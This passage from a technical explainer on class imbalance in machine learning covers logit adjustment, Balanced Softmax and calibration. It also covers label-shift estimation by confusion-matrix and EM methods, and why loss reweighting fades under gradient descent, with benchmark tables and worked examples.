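After training, the model predicts the class with the largest unadjusted logit z_c. With τ = 1, the loss is the same as Balanced Softmax, which Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*. Balanced Softmax multiplies exp(z_c) by the class size n_c instead of the prior, but the total number of examples cancels. In *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026), both losses gave a balanced accuracy of about 0.63 on an artificial ten-class problem with an imbalance factor of 30, compared with about 0.16 for ordinary cross-entropy.

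Subtracting the log prior after training and adding it during training both remove the class priors from the predictions. In both cases, training fits a set of scores to the training data, priors included. In ordinary training those scores are the logits, so one has to subtract the log priors afterwards. Balanced Softmax instead fits the scores z_c + log π_c. The added term accounts for the class frequencies, so the network learns logits z_c without them, and prediction uses z_c alone.

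The two methods agree on the worked example. The training data give the rare class odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 1 to 4. In Balanced Softmax, the prior term multiplies the odds by 1/99. The plain logits must therefore give odds of 99 to 4, or about 25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.96, as before.

A real network may still end up with different logits under the two methods, because the loss has many local minima and the added term changes the path of training. Menon and colleagues measured balanced error, which is 100% minus balanced accuracy, averaged over five runs:

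| Balanced error (%) | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Corrected after training, τ = 1 | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Corrected after training, best τ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Corrected in the loss, τ = 1 | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

At the same coefficient, correcting in the loss was better than correcting after training on all four datasets, but by less than a point on three. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Balanced Softmax was ahead by 0.8 points on ImageNet-LT, and the methods were practically tied on iNaturalist. Someone who already has a trained model can get most of the benefit by correcting its predictions.

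Correcting afterwards also makes it easy to change the priors again, for example each month. A model trained with Balanced Softmax can do this too. Its logits correspond to equal priors, so adding log π'_c adapts them to any new frequencies. (The next section deals with frequencies that are unknown.)

### Correcting only once

Menon and colleagues warn against combining the two methods. Balanced Softmax has already removed the priors, so subtracting them again would raise the 0.96 in the example to more than 0.999, and the classifier would wrongly predict rare classes in many cases.

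Combining Balanced Softmax with class-balanced batches, as in the retraining experiment described earlier, can also overcorrect. Ren and colleagues calculate that the combination weights each class roughly in proportion to 1/n_c² instead of 1/n_c. In their tests, it lowered accuracy from 50.4% to 47.4% on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, but raised it from 83.7% to 84.8% on CIFAR-10-LT, so the overcorrection does not always hurt, at least with only ten classes.

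*Beyond Logit Adjustment* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrected image networks whose last layers had already been retrained on balanced batches, and scored them on test images whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses. On Places-LT, recall on the most common fifth of classes fell from 37.9% to 30.4%, while recall on the rest rose only from 46.3% to 47.9%. The uncorrected network already did better on the rarer classes, so there was probably little left to correct. On ImageNet-LT, where recall had still been much higher on the common classes, the same correction raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.5%.

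### What Fisher consistency guarantees

Predicting the class with the largest p(x|c), or equivalently the largest p(c|x)/π_c, minimises balanced error. A training loss is Fisher consistent for balanced error if minimising its population average leads to these predictions when there is no limit on what the model can represent.

Menon and colleagues prove this for the adjusted loss with τ = 1. The reason is short. Cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax output equals p(c|x). In the adjusted loss, that output comes from z_c + τ log π_c, so at the minimum

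z_c + τ log π_c = log p(c|x) + constant

Replacing log p(c|x) with log p(x|c) + log π_c, by Bayes' rule, gives

z_c = log p(x|c) + (1 − τ) log π_c + constant

where the constant is the same for every class. With τ = 1 the prior disappears. With a smaller τ, common classes keep an unearned advantage, and with a larger one, rare classes gain one. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, prove that the guarantee fails for every τ other than one.

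They also show that other coefficients can be consistent if the rest of the loss changes too. One such loss replaces −log p with (1 − p^q)/q, for q between 0 and 1, and uses the coefficient 1/(1 − q). Training with this loss gave a balanced error of 53.7% on CIFAR-100-LT, compared with 56.2% for the adjusted loss with τ = 1.

Consistency guarantees little about a particular network trained on a particular dataset. Cortes and colleagues give an example with linear classifiers whose weight vectors have a fixed length. Minimizing the adjusted loss with τ = 1 gives the wrong boundary, even though one of these classifiers has the right one.

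Even for models without such limits, the guarantee is weak when a class is very rare. Cortes and colleagues prove that if the average loss over the population is t above its minimum, the excess balanced error, summed over classes, is at most √(2t)/π_min, where π_min is the prior of the rarest class. In ImageNet-LT that prior is 5/115,846. To guarantee an average recall within 10 percentage points of the best possible, t would have to be below about 0.00001. Networks may do much better than this bound.

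### Why the probabilities must be well calibrated

Correcting a trained model's predictions assumes that its softmax output is close to p(c|x). The model should at least be calibrated, meaning that among inputs to which it gives a class a probability of 20%, about 20% should belong to that class. Neural networks are often too confident, which can make the correction fail.

Suppose the rare class has a training prior of 0.01 and a true probability of 0.02 for some input. With equal priors, that probability becomes 0.67, so the right label is the rare class. An overconfident network whose logits are all twice as large as they should be gives the rare class a probability of only 0.0004. The correction raises this to 0.04, so the predicted label is still wrong.

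One way to fix this is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same number, here 2, before correcting for the priors. The other is to keep the logits unchanged and set τ = 2. Both give the same label, because dividing every score z_c − τ log π_c by τ does not change which is largest. According to Menon and colleagues, this is why a coefficient other than one matters in practice.

A single temperature cannot fix every kind of error. Zhu and colleagues averaged the probabilities that networks gave each class over their own training images. With ordinary training on CIFAR-100-LT, the average for tail classes was 72% below their share of the images. On ImageNet-LT, it was 13% below. These networks gave common classes more probability than the class frequencies justify, so subtracting the log prior once may be too little.

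Calibration also does not replace the correction. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that calibration improves the probability estimates but does not adapt them to new priors, so a model calibrated on patients from August still needs a correction for patients from January.

### Is one the best coefficient?

Ren and colleagues derived a coefficient of 1/4 from a bound on test error, but found that a coefficient of 1 worked better. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, accuracy was 45.3% with ordinary softmax, 46.4% with a coefficient of 1/4 and 50.3% with a coefficient of 1.

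Zhu and colleagues trained networks with coefficients from 1.0 to 1.3, and tried higher values where the trend suggested it. On most datasets, the best average recall came from a coefficient other than one. This does not contradict the consistency theorem, which applies to unlimited data. The researchers give a rough argument for making the coefficient adjustable, but it does not predict the best value, so they searched for it.

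Their results for Places-LT show the effect in test recall (%):

| Coefficient | Head | Tail | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 35.5 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| 1.2 | 35.5 | 23.8 | 30.6 |
| 1.3 | 34.9 | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| 1.4 | 33.1 | 26.1 | 30.1 |
| 1.5 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| 1.6 | 31.2 | 29.4 | 30.2 |

Increasing the coefficient from 1.1 to 1.6 raised tail recall by 9 points and lowered head recall by 4, while overall recall stayed within about 1 point. The coefficient therefore affects the balance of recall between head and tail classes much more than it affects overall recall.

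A coefficient of 1.3 beat 1.2 by only 0.03 points, far less than the variation between training runs. Zhu and colleagues also appear to have chosen it by its test recall, which favours values that scored well by chance. Over five runs, 1.3 averaged 30.1% overall, compared with 30.7% in the sweep. Balanced Softmax averaged 29.4%, so there is still a gain, but it is smaller than the sweep indicated.

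The gains elsewhere were mostly small as well. Over five runs, the selected coefficients raised average recall by 0.5 points on ImageNet-LT, 0.8 on iNaturalist and 0.4 on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100. The gain on CIFAR-10-LT was larger, at 2.4 points with the same imbalance factor. Menon and colleagues found the same pattern when they corrected predictions after training. The best coefficient lowered balanced error by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10-LT and by less than 0.4 on the other three datasets. A coefficient of one is therefore a good default, and tuning it usually brings only a small improvement.

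### Choosing the coefficient without the test set

The coefficient should be tuned on labelled data used for neither training nor the final test. Cortes and colleagues tuned their losses on held-out validation data, and Wang and colleagues tuned the coefficient on a separate calibration set.

For a correction after training, this costs almost nothing:

1. Before training, set aside some examples of every class.
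2. Run the trained network on them once and store the logits.
3. Subtract τ log π_c for a range of values of τ, and compute the recall of each class every time.
4. Choose the τ with the highest average recall. If the model will face known, unequal frequencies, use z_c + τ log(π'_c/π_c) instead, and weight each class's recall by its new frequency.

The validation set does not have to be balanced, because recall is computed class by class. As an alternative, Menon and colleagues suggest choosing τ by how well calibrated the probabilities are on held-out data, measured for example by log loss.

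If the correction is inside the loss, each value of τ requires a new training run. It is therefore reasonable to start with τ = 1 and try a few larger values only if validation recall is still higher on the head classes.

Rare classes make validation noisy. With one held-out image for each of ImageNet-LT's 1,000 classes, the standard error is up to 1.6 percentage points for average recall and about 4 for recall on the 136 tail classes. Comparing values of τ on the same held-out images removes some of this noise, and repeating the comparison with different held-out images removes more. Even so, a half-point difference is rarely a good reason to move away from τ = 1. Holding out an image also removes a fifth of the training data from a five-image class, so it makes sense to retrain on all the data once τ is fixed.

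### The price in head recall and false alarms

Removing the priors makes the model predict rare classes more often. Some of those extra predictions are wrong, which is why head recall fell in the earlier ImageNet-LT results. Larger coefficients usually lower head recall further. On iNaturalist, however, the coefficient that Zhu and colleagues selected raised average recall in all three groups.

The loss of precision depends on the class frequencies in deployment. In the example, if the rare class still makes up 1% of cases, a model corrected for equal priors assigns every input with an uncorrected probability above 0.01 to the rare class. If the uncorrected probabilities are well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 inputs with a probability of 0.20 are false alarms. Near the threshold, there are about 99 false alarms for every true case.

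That can still be the right policy. A threshold of 0.01 is optimal if missing a rare case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which might be true of a dangerous disease with a cheap follow-up test. It would be a poor choice for a system that sends every flagged patient to surgery. (The section on pretrained models returns to precision with a benchmark on single cells.)

### No new information about the input

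A correction after training leaves the feature vectors unchanged. With two classes, it also preserves the ranking of the inputs, so if the model gave one patient a higher probability of illness than another, it still does. As an extreme example, a model that ignores its input and always gives the rare class a probability equal to its frequency, say 0.01, is perfectly calibrated, but after correction for equal priors it gives every patient a probability of 0.5.

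With many classes, the correction shifts the score difference between any two of them by the same amount for every input. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model trained on many cats and few leopards. It gives three photographs these probabilities:

| Photograph | Cat | Leopard | Shift needed in favour of leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear leopard | 56% | 44% | More than 0.24 |
| Distant leopard | 70% | 30% | More than 0.85 |
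| Cat | 67% | 33% | Less than 0.71 |

The shift needed to change a prediction from one class to another is the logarithm of the ratio of their predicted probabilities. If one photograph needs a shift above 0.85 to be classified correctly and another needs a shift below 0.71, any fixed correction gets at least one of them wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the model's scores rank two inputs in the wrong order for a pair of classes.

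They therefore built a method that varies the correction with the input, using features such as the score gaps between the leading classes. It gained only 0.2 to 0.4 points over the best fixed shifts they could learn on ImageNet-LT, Places-LT and iNaturalist. On a rare-disease benchmark, accuracy rose from 66% to 86%, but with only 32 test cases, the gain could plausibly be from 6 to 31 points. On that benchmark, the method also used a measure of how similar different diseases' symptoms are, which the original model did not have.

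Balanced Softmax acts during training, so it can change the features, but it doesn't add training examples. Zhu and colleagues tested it on images of 1,203 kinds of object, cropped from larger photographs, with between 1 and 50,550 training images per class. It raised recall from 9% to 24% on medium classes, but only from 0.3% to 2.4% on tail classes. A larger coefficient raised tail recall to 3.3%.

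## Estimating class frequencies where the model is used

Correcting for new class priors requires knowing them, but they are often unknown. In January, for example, the pneumonia clinic has thousands of new X-rays but few confirmed diagnoses. Under label shift, the clinic can still use the model's predictions on those unlabelled X-rays to estimate how common pneumonia has become.

Counting a classifier's predictions gives the wrong class frequencies. The detector in the earlier example flags about 5% of patients in January, although 10% have pneumonia, because it finds only half the cases. A better estimate has to correct for the classifier's errors.

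The estimate matters if the aim is high accuracy or precision at the new frequencies. Anyone aiming for high balanced accuracy can skip it and correct for equal priors instead.

### The confusion-matrix method

Take a model that flags members of one rare class. Labelled validation data give its recall r and its false-positive rate f, the share of other inputs that it flags by mistake. Under label shift, both rates stay the same in use. If the rare class makes up an unknown share π' of the new inputs, the model flags a share

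s = r π' + f (1 − π')

Solving for the unknown share gives

π' = (s − f) / (r − f)

Suppose recall is 0.60, the false-positive rate is 0.02, and the model flags 7.8% of the new inputs. The rare class then makes up 10% of those inputs, since (0.078 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.058 / 0.58 = 0.10.

Lipton and colleagues use the same idea for any number of classes. Let C_ij be the share of validation examples of class j that the model assigns to class i, and let q_i be the share of new inputs that it assigns to class i. Then

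q_i = Σ_j C_ij π'_j

With K classes, this gives K equations in K unknowns, and the solution is π' = C⁻¹ q. The estimate converges to the true priors as both datasets grow, even if the model is biased or poorly calibrated.

However, the matrix C must have an inverse. If the model cannot distinguish two classes, their columns in C are equal, and we can estimate only their combined frequency from the predictions. If a rare class is never the model's top prediction, its row contains only zeros. In that case, Lipton and colleagues suggest averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting top predictions, or merging the problem classes. Neither option helps with a class missing from the labelled data.

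### Too few validation examples of a rare class

If the true recall in the example is 0.40 instead of 0.60, the same flag rate of 7.8% implies a share of 0.058 / 0.38, or 15%.

An error of this size is quite possible with 10 validation examples of the rare class, because a model whose true recall is 0.40 finds at least 6 of them about one time in six. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of recall is about 1.5 percentage points, and varying recall by two standard errors either way gives an estimated rare-class share between 9.5% and 10.5%. The number of new inputs also matters, because with 1,000 of them, chance variation in the flagged share adds a standard error of about 1.5 points to the estimate even if recall and the false-positive rate are known exactly.

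Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound for the method that depends on the smallest singular value of a confusion matrix whose entries are shares of the whole validation set. Even for a perfect classifier, this value is only the prior of the rarest class, which is 5/115,846 in ImageNet-LT. With data this long-tailed, the bound would apply only with more than a trillion validation examples. Real estimates may need far fewer, but Lipton and colleagues advise collecting the same number of labelled examples for each class where possible.

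The instability also appears in experiments. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 50, then corrected them for several kinds of randomly drawn test frequencies. Average accuracy ranged from 40.6% to 50.7% with confusion-matrix estimates, and from 49.6% to 52.7% with the likelihood method described below.

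One remedy is to pull uncertain estimates towards the training frequencies. In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimate how far each ratio π'_c/π_c lies from 1, penalising large differences more heavily when the confusion matrix is more uncertain. They then multiply the estimated differences by a number λ between 0 and 1. If the rare class made up 1% of the training data and the estimate is 10%, λ = 0.5 gives 5.5%. Setting λ = 0 means no correction, which may be best when there are very few new inputs.

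On small image datasets, partial correction raised accuracy by at least 10% over both full correction and no correction when new inputs were scarce. However, it introduces bias when the frequencies have changed a lot. In one of Hu and Barria's tests, with an imbalance factor of only 5 in training, the regularised estimates had a KL divergence of 0.61 from the true frequencies (zero is a perfect match), compared with 0.07 for the unregularised estimates. Accuracy after correction was 63.0% with regularisation and 68.3% without it.

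### The likelihood method

Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method in the 2002 paper that set out the prior correction. It uses the model's probabilities instead of its error rates:

1. Start with the training priors as the estimate.
2. Correct the model's probabilities for every new input, using the current estimate as the new priors.
3. Average the corrected probabilities for each class over all new inputs. These averages are the next estimate.
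4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For m new inputs x_1 to x_m, one round replaces π'_c with

(1/m) Σ_k [ (π'_c / π_c) p(c|x_k) / Σ_d (π'_d / π_d) p(d|x_k) ]

This is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Step 2 is the expectation step and step 3 the maximisation step. Each round raises the likelihood of the new inputs, or leaves it unchanged, by increasing

Σ_k log Σ_c (π'_c / π_c) p(c|x_k)

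Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) prove in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this function is concave, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

In the earlier example, the rare class made up 1% of the training data. Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.23 for every flagged input and 0.004 for every other input, and both probabilities are correct at the training frequencies. When the model flags 7.8% of new inputs, the estimate of the rare class's frequency rises from 1% to 2.2%, 4.0%, 5.9% and 7.4% over the first four rounds. It eventually settles at 10%, the same answer as before.

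### Why calibration matters for the likelihood method

Now suppose the model is overconfident and gives every flagged input a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.23. The rare class still makes up 1% of inputs, and the model still flags 2.6% of all inputs. The likelihood method now gives an estimate of 3.4%, and this apparent outbreak is caused entirely by poor calibration.

Alexandari and colleagues recommend two changes. The first is to calibrate the model on held-out data by replacing each logit z_c with

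z_c / T + b_c

where T is a temperature shared by all classes and b_c is a separate adjustment for each class. Temperature scaling alone often left some classes with average probabilities that were too high or too low, and the b_c terms correct this.

The other change is to set the old priors to the model's average probabilities on held-out data instead of the observed class frequencies. In the false outbreak, the average probability for the rare class is 1.7%. With 1.7% as the old prior, the estimate stays at 1.7%, so the ratio of new to old priors is 1 and the predictions don't change. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with enough data and no shift, the method leaves the priors unchanged only if they equal these averages.

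They compared the methods on CIFAR-100 under a strong simulated shift, with 10,000 held-out images and 10,000 new ones. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated ratios π'_c/π_c:

| | No calibration | Temperature only | Temperature and class adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix (average probabilities) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Regularised confusion matrix | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
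| Likelihood | 1.72 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Calibration moved the likelihood method from worst to best. The same calibration also improved predictions in a test on retinal photographs, where the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%. Correcting the predictions with likelihood estimates raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration and by 4.6 with it.

However, the CIFAR-100 test used networks trained on balanced data. In long-tailed data, a rare class may have too few held-out examples to determine its adjustment b_c, so the likelihood method's advantage may be smaller.

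### How the two methods are related

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the confusion-matrix and likelihood methods solve the same problem, which is to find the mixture of classes that would produce the model's outputs on the new data. The confusion-matrix method usually uses only the predicted class, while the likelihood method uses the probabilities for all classes.

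This explains why the two methods agreed in the example, where the probabilities contained no more information than the flags. A real network might give one flagged input a probability of 0.55 and another 0.99, and counting flags discards this difference. When Garg and colleagues calibrated the probabilities using only a confusion matrix, the likelihood method performed about as well as the confusion-matrix method. With finer calibration, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower.

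The likelihood method provably converges to the true class frequencies under two conditions. First, among inputs that receive the same list of probabilities, the actual class frequencies must match that list. Calibrating each class separately does not guarantee this. Second, the confusion matrix of average probabilities must be invertible. If the model treats two classes as identical, the matrix has no inverse and the method cannot separate their frequencies.

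### Long-tailed training with unknown test frequencies

Long-tailed training data make both the confusion matrix and the calibration harder to estimate for rare classes. Wei, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Label Shift Correction for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, avoid estimating either by training a small neural network to estimate the class frequencies in the test set. "Test-agnostic" means that these frequencies are unknown.

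One method trains a small network to estimate class frequencies from the average logits of an already trained classifier. Its training examples come from many subsets of the training images, each with different, known class frequencies. For each subset, the network receives the classifier's logits averaged over the images and learns to predict the class frequencies. In use, it receives the average logits of the new images, and its estimate is used in the usual prior correction.

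The small network takes average logits as input rather than average probabilities. The classifier has overfitted its training images, so its average probabilities on them almost match the true frequencies. Given those probabilities, the small network would learn to copy its input, which fails on new images. Wei and colleagues also found that classifiers trained to do well on rare classes gave those classes inflated logits. They therefore set the smallest logits of each image to zero before averaging, and use a rough first estimate of whether head or tail classes are more common to decide how many.

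The table shows their results on ImageNet-LT. In "forward" tests, the classes that are common in training are also common in the test set, and in "backward" tests the order is reversed. The number is the imbalance factor of the test set.

| Accuracy (%) | No correction | Estimated frequencies | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, 50 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 72.8 |
| Forward, 5 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
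| Equal | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Backward, 5 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Backward, 50 | 48.4 | 57.3 | 57.5 |

Correcting with estimated class frequencies gave nearly all the benefit of using the true ones. The gain was large only when the test frequencies were far from equal, because the classifier already suited equal frequencies. When small logits were not set to zero at test time, accuracy in the most imbalanced forward test fell to 64.5%, well below the accuracy without correction.

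The paper also reports much lower accuracy for the confusion-matrix and likelihood methods, but this comparison is probably unfair. The confusion-matrix method scored 48.2% on the balanced version of the test, close to the 48.0% of an ordinary softmax network, so it seems to have started from a much weaker classifier than the one used for the table. The new method's gains on CIFAR-100-LT are more reliable. It improved four different long-tailed classifiers, by 1.3 to 6.5 points in the most imbalanced backward test.

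### Bayesian and incremental estimates

Hu and Barria tackle the shortage of data by adding a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over possible lists of class frequencies. Its parameter α_c changes the averaging step of the EM algorithm, so that the new estimate for class c is proportional to

α_c − 1 + Σ_k (corrected probability of class c for input x_k)

The extra term, α_c − 1, has the same effect as adding that many examples of class c. An earlier Bayesian method used the same α for every class, but Hu and Barria let α differ between classes and update it each round in proportion to the current frequency estimates.

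They tested this on ImageNet-LT with an imbalance factor of 50 in the test set and the classes in random order:

| | KL divergence from true frequencies | Accuracy after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.58 | 46.0 |
| Confusion matrix | 0.35 | 50.9 |
| Earlier Bayesian method | 0.23 | 51.2 |
| Hu and Barria's method | 0.18 | 52.8 |

The likelihood method did much worse in Hu and Barria's tests than in those by Alexandari and colleagues. Poor calibration could explain much of the difference, because Hu and Barria seem to have used the network's raw probabilities.

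Better estimates of class frequencies do not always improve accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with a training imbalance factor of 5, Hu and Barria's method reduced the divergence to 0.05, from 0.11 with the likelihood method, but its accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 68.5% for the likelihood method. A possible reason is that a better estimate changes the prior correction's predictions for only some inputs. If a class made up 1% of the training data, raising its estimated frequency from 10% to 15% lowers the probability needed to predict it from 0.083 to 0.054, so only inputs with probabilities between those two values receive a different label.

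*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) updates its estimate of the class frequencies one input at a time. It first counts the predicted classes among the inputs on which the model is most confident. It then takes the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each prediction using the counts so far, and adds the result to the counts. Finally, it corrects the predictions for all inputs again using the resulting frequencies, and recounts.

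On CIFAR-10 under a moderate shift, with 2,500 validation images and class-specific calibration, this gave a mean squared error of 0.0006 in the estimated ratios, compared with 0.0012 for the likelihood method. Under a strong shift and without calibration, the regularised confusion-matrix method was better than both.

These results come from balanced training data with ten classes, and the method may work less well on long-tailed data. It counts only the top prediction for each input, so a rare class that never comes first gets an estimate of zero, even if the model's probabilities are perfect. The lowest recall of any class also determines how many inputs belong to the confident group, and on such data this recall can be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the average recall instead in these cases.

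They also found that correcting for the estimated frequencies under a strong shift raised accuracy slightly but lowered average recall significantly. This is expected when many classes are almost absent from the new data, because the corrected model rarely predicts them.

### Frequencies that drift over time

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* points out that most of these methods need a batch of new inputs, but class frequencies may change while the batch is accumulating. Using only recent inputs keeps the estimate current but makes it noisier. For example, a class might make up 1% of inputs and be detected with a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. The standard error of its estimated frequency is then about 0.9 percentage points after 1,000 inputs, almost as large as the frequency itself, and about 0.09 points after 100,000. A clinic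 with 1,000 patients a day could therefore notice a large outbreak within a day, but not a rise from 1% to 1.5%.

If class frequencies change only occasionally, Lipton and colleagues suggest first testing whether the distribution of the model's predictions has changed, and correcting the model only if it has. This avoids adding noise to a model that needs no correction.

Online methods instead update the estimate with every input or small batch. Hu and Barria credit Wu and colleagues with introducing the first such method for label shift in 2021, using online gradient descent. Baby and colleagues later treated the problem as online regression and guaranteed low regret, which here means little extra loss compared with a sequence of models that may change at every step.

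Hu and Barria's online version adjusts its estimate slightly after each input. With larger adjustments, it reacts faster but its estimate has more error. The estimates settled after about 1,500 to 2,000 images on CIFAR-100 and after 10,000 or more on ImageNet-LT, which has ten times as many classes. In the ImageNet-LT test described above, accuracy was 52.2%, 0.6 points below the batch version.

Wei and colleagues kept a moving average of their estimates instead. On ImageNet-LT with a backward imbalance factor of 50, accuracy was 48.4% without correction, 52.3% with correction when images arrived one at a time, and 57.3% with correction when all images were available at once. Receiving images one at a time reduced accuracy less under milder shifts.

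In both sets of experiments, the images arrived in sequence, but their underlying class frequencies stayed fixed. The results therefore measure how quickly a method adapts to new frequencies and may overstate how well it would track frequencies that keep changing.

### When the inputs within a class change too

All these estimates assume that each class looks the same as it did in the labelled data. Suppose a new scanner raises the false-positive rate from 2% to 5%, while the rare class still makes up 1% of inputs. The model now flags 5.55% of inputs, and the formula gives (0.0555 − 0.02) / 0.58, or about 6%. This is about six times the true frequency, and the share of flagged inputs does not reveal the error.

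Lipton and colleagues propose a check that needs no new labels. Weight each validation example by the estimated ratio π'_c/π_c for its class, then compare the weighted examples with the new inputs:

d = ‖ (1/n) Σ_i (π'_(y_i) / π_(y_i)) φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ_j φ(x'_j) ‖

Here x_i and y_i are the inputs and classes of the n validation examples, x'_j are the m new inputs, and φ turns an input into a list of features. The validation examples should have the same class frequencies as the original training data. Under label shift, weighting the validation examples reproduces the new mix of classes, so d should be no larger than sampling error would explain.

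The check should use detailed features, such as the network's feature vector. If it used only the flags, it would nearly always pass, because the estimate was chosen to match the share of flagged inputs. Even with detailed features, the check can miss a change in a rare class, because the class contributes little to the averages.

Labelling a few of the new inputs is a more direct check. In the scanner example, the estimated frequency of 6% implies that about two thirds of the flagged inputs belong to the rare class, but the true share is about 11%. Someone who labelled 50 flagged inputs would therefore expect about 33 from the rare class but find only about 5.

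Small violations of the label shift assumption are probably common. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed together with treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself. They built a benchmark for such mixed shifts from 14 datasets, including satellite images, tumour scans and online comments. The inputs within each class differ naturally between the original and new data, for example because the scans come from different hospitals. The researchers also changed the class frequencies, which gave 560 pairs of original and new datasets.

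One study tested 13 methods of domain adaptation, which train a model on labelled original data and adapt it with unlabelled new data. Many of these methods helped when the class frequencies stayed the same. When the frequencies changed severely, though, they were often less accurate than a model trained only on the original data. Several methods designed for mixed shifts also often failed to beat that model.

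Two additions made the ordinary methods much more reliable. The first balanced the classes during training, in both the original data and the new data, using the model's predicted labels for the new data. The second estimated the new class frequencies after training and used them to correct the model's predictions. Together, they often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class frequencies changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when frequencies stayed the same.

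This suggests that estimated frequencies can still be useful when label shift holds only approximately, although balancing the data may explain part of the gain. It is less clear how well the newer estimators work in that situation, since the methods of Wei and colleagues and of Hu and Barria assume that p(x|y) stays fixed, and Zhang and colleagues leave the mixed case to future work.

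## Reweighting, resampling and regularising during training

Prior correction adjusts a network's logits. An older approach makes rare classes count more during training by giving their examples larger weights or sampling them more often. Both approaches lead to the same classifier with unlimited data, but they can give very different results in large networks trained on limited data.

### What weights and resampling optimise

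Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight ω_c that depends on its class c. The usual weight is ω_c = 1/π_c. This gives every class a total weight of π_c × 1/π_c = 1, so all classes count equally. With unlimited data, the weighted cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax output for class c is

ω_c π_c p(x|c) / Σ_d ω_d π_d p(x|d)

The weights therefore have the same effect as making the class priors proportional to ω_c π_c. Inverse-frequency weights cancel the priors, as Balanced Softmax does.

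Milder weights cancel only part of the imbalance. With ω_c = 1/√π_c, ImageNet-LT's imbalance factor falls from 256 to an effective 16. The class-balanced loss of Cui and colleagues weights class c by (1 − β)/(1 − β^(n_c)). These weights are equal at β = 0 and approach inverse-frequency weights as β approaches 1. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the smallest class gets 20 times the weight of the largest at β = 0.99, and 79 times at β = 0.999.

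Oversampling draws rare examples more often, which produces the class-balanced batches described earlier. On average, this gives the same update as inverse-frequency weights, but it spreads a rare image's influence over many small steps instead of a few large ones. Undersampling discards surplus common examples. It also targets balanced accuracy and would have no downside with unlimited data, but on ImageNet-LT it would keep only 5,000 of the 115,846 training images.

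### Why weights lose their effect

Loss weights matter most when a model can't classify every training example correctly, because they then influence which errors it makes. A large network can often classify every training example correctly, so the weights matter less.

A small example shows what happens then. Put one common training example at −1 on a line and one rare example at +1. The model computes the score wx + b and predicts the rare class if the score is positive. Give the rare example a weight of 256, and use the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy once the model is confident:

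256 × exp(−(w + b)) + exp(−(w − b))

Gradient descent with very small steps, starting from w = b = 0, gives

| Training time | w | b | Boundary (−b/w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.6 | −0.70 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 2.8 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | 12.7 | 2.8 | −0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.3 | 2.8 | −0.16 |

At first, the weight pushes the boundary close to the common example. But b levels off at half the logarithm of 256, while w keeps growing because a larger w always lowers the loss, so the boundary slowly returns to 0, where it would be without weighting. Including 256 copies of the rare example would give the same loss, so the effect of oversampling fades too.

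Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove a general version for linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss gives weights that follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the closest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ.

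Each example's influence on the boundary shrinks exponentially with its score, so as the scores grow, only the examples closest to the boundary still matter. Multiplying an example's loss by ω has the same effect as lowering its score by log ω, a fixed amount that becomes negligible as the scores grow. The final boundary therefore depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Undersampling can still change the boundary because it may remove some of the closest examples.

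The same argument applies to a constant added to a logit during training, including the log prior in Balanced Softmax. Balanced Softmax works well in practice, which suggests that ordinary training stops far short of this limit. Soudry and colleagues show that training approaches the limit very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks only as 1/log t.

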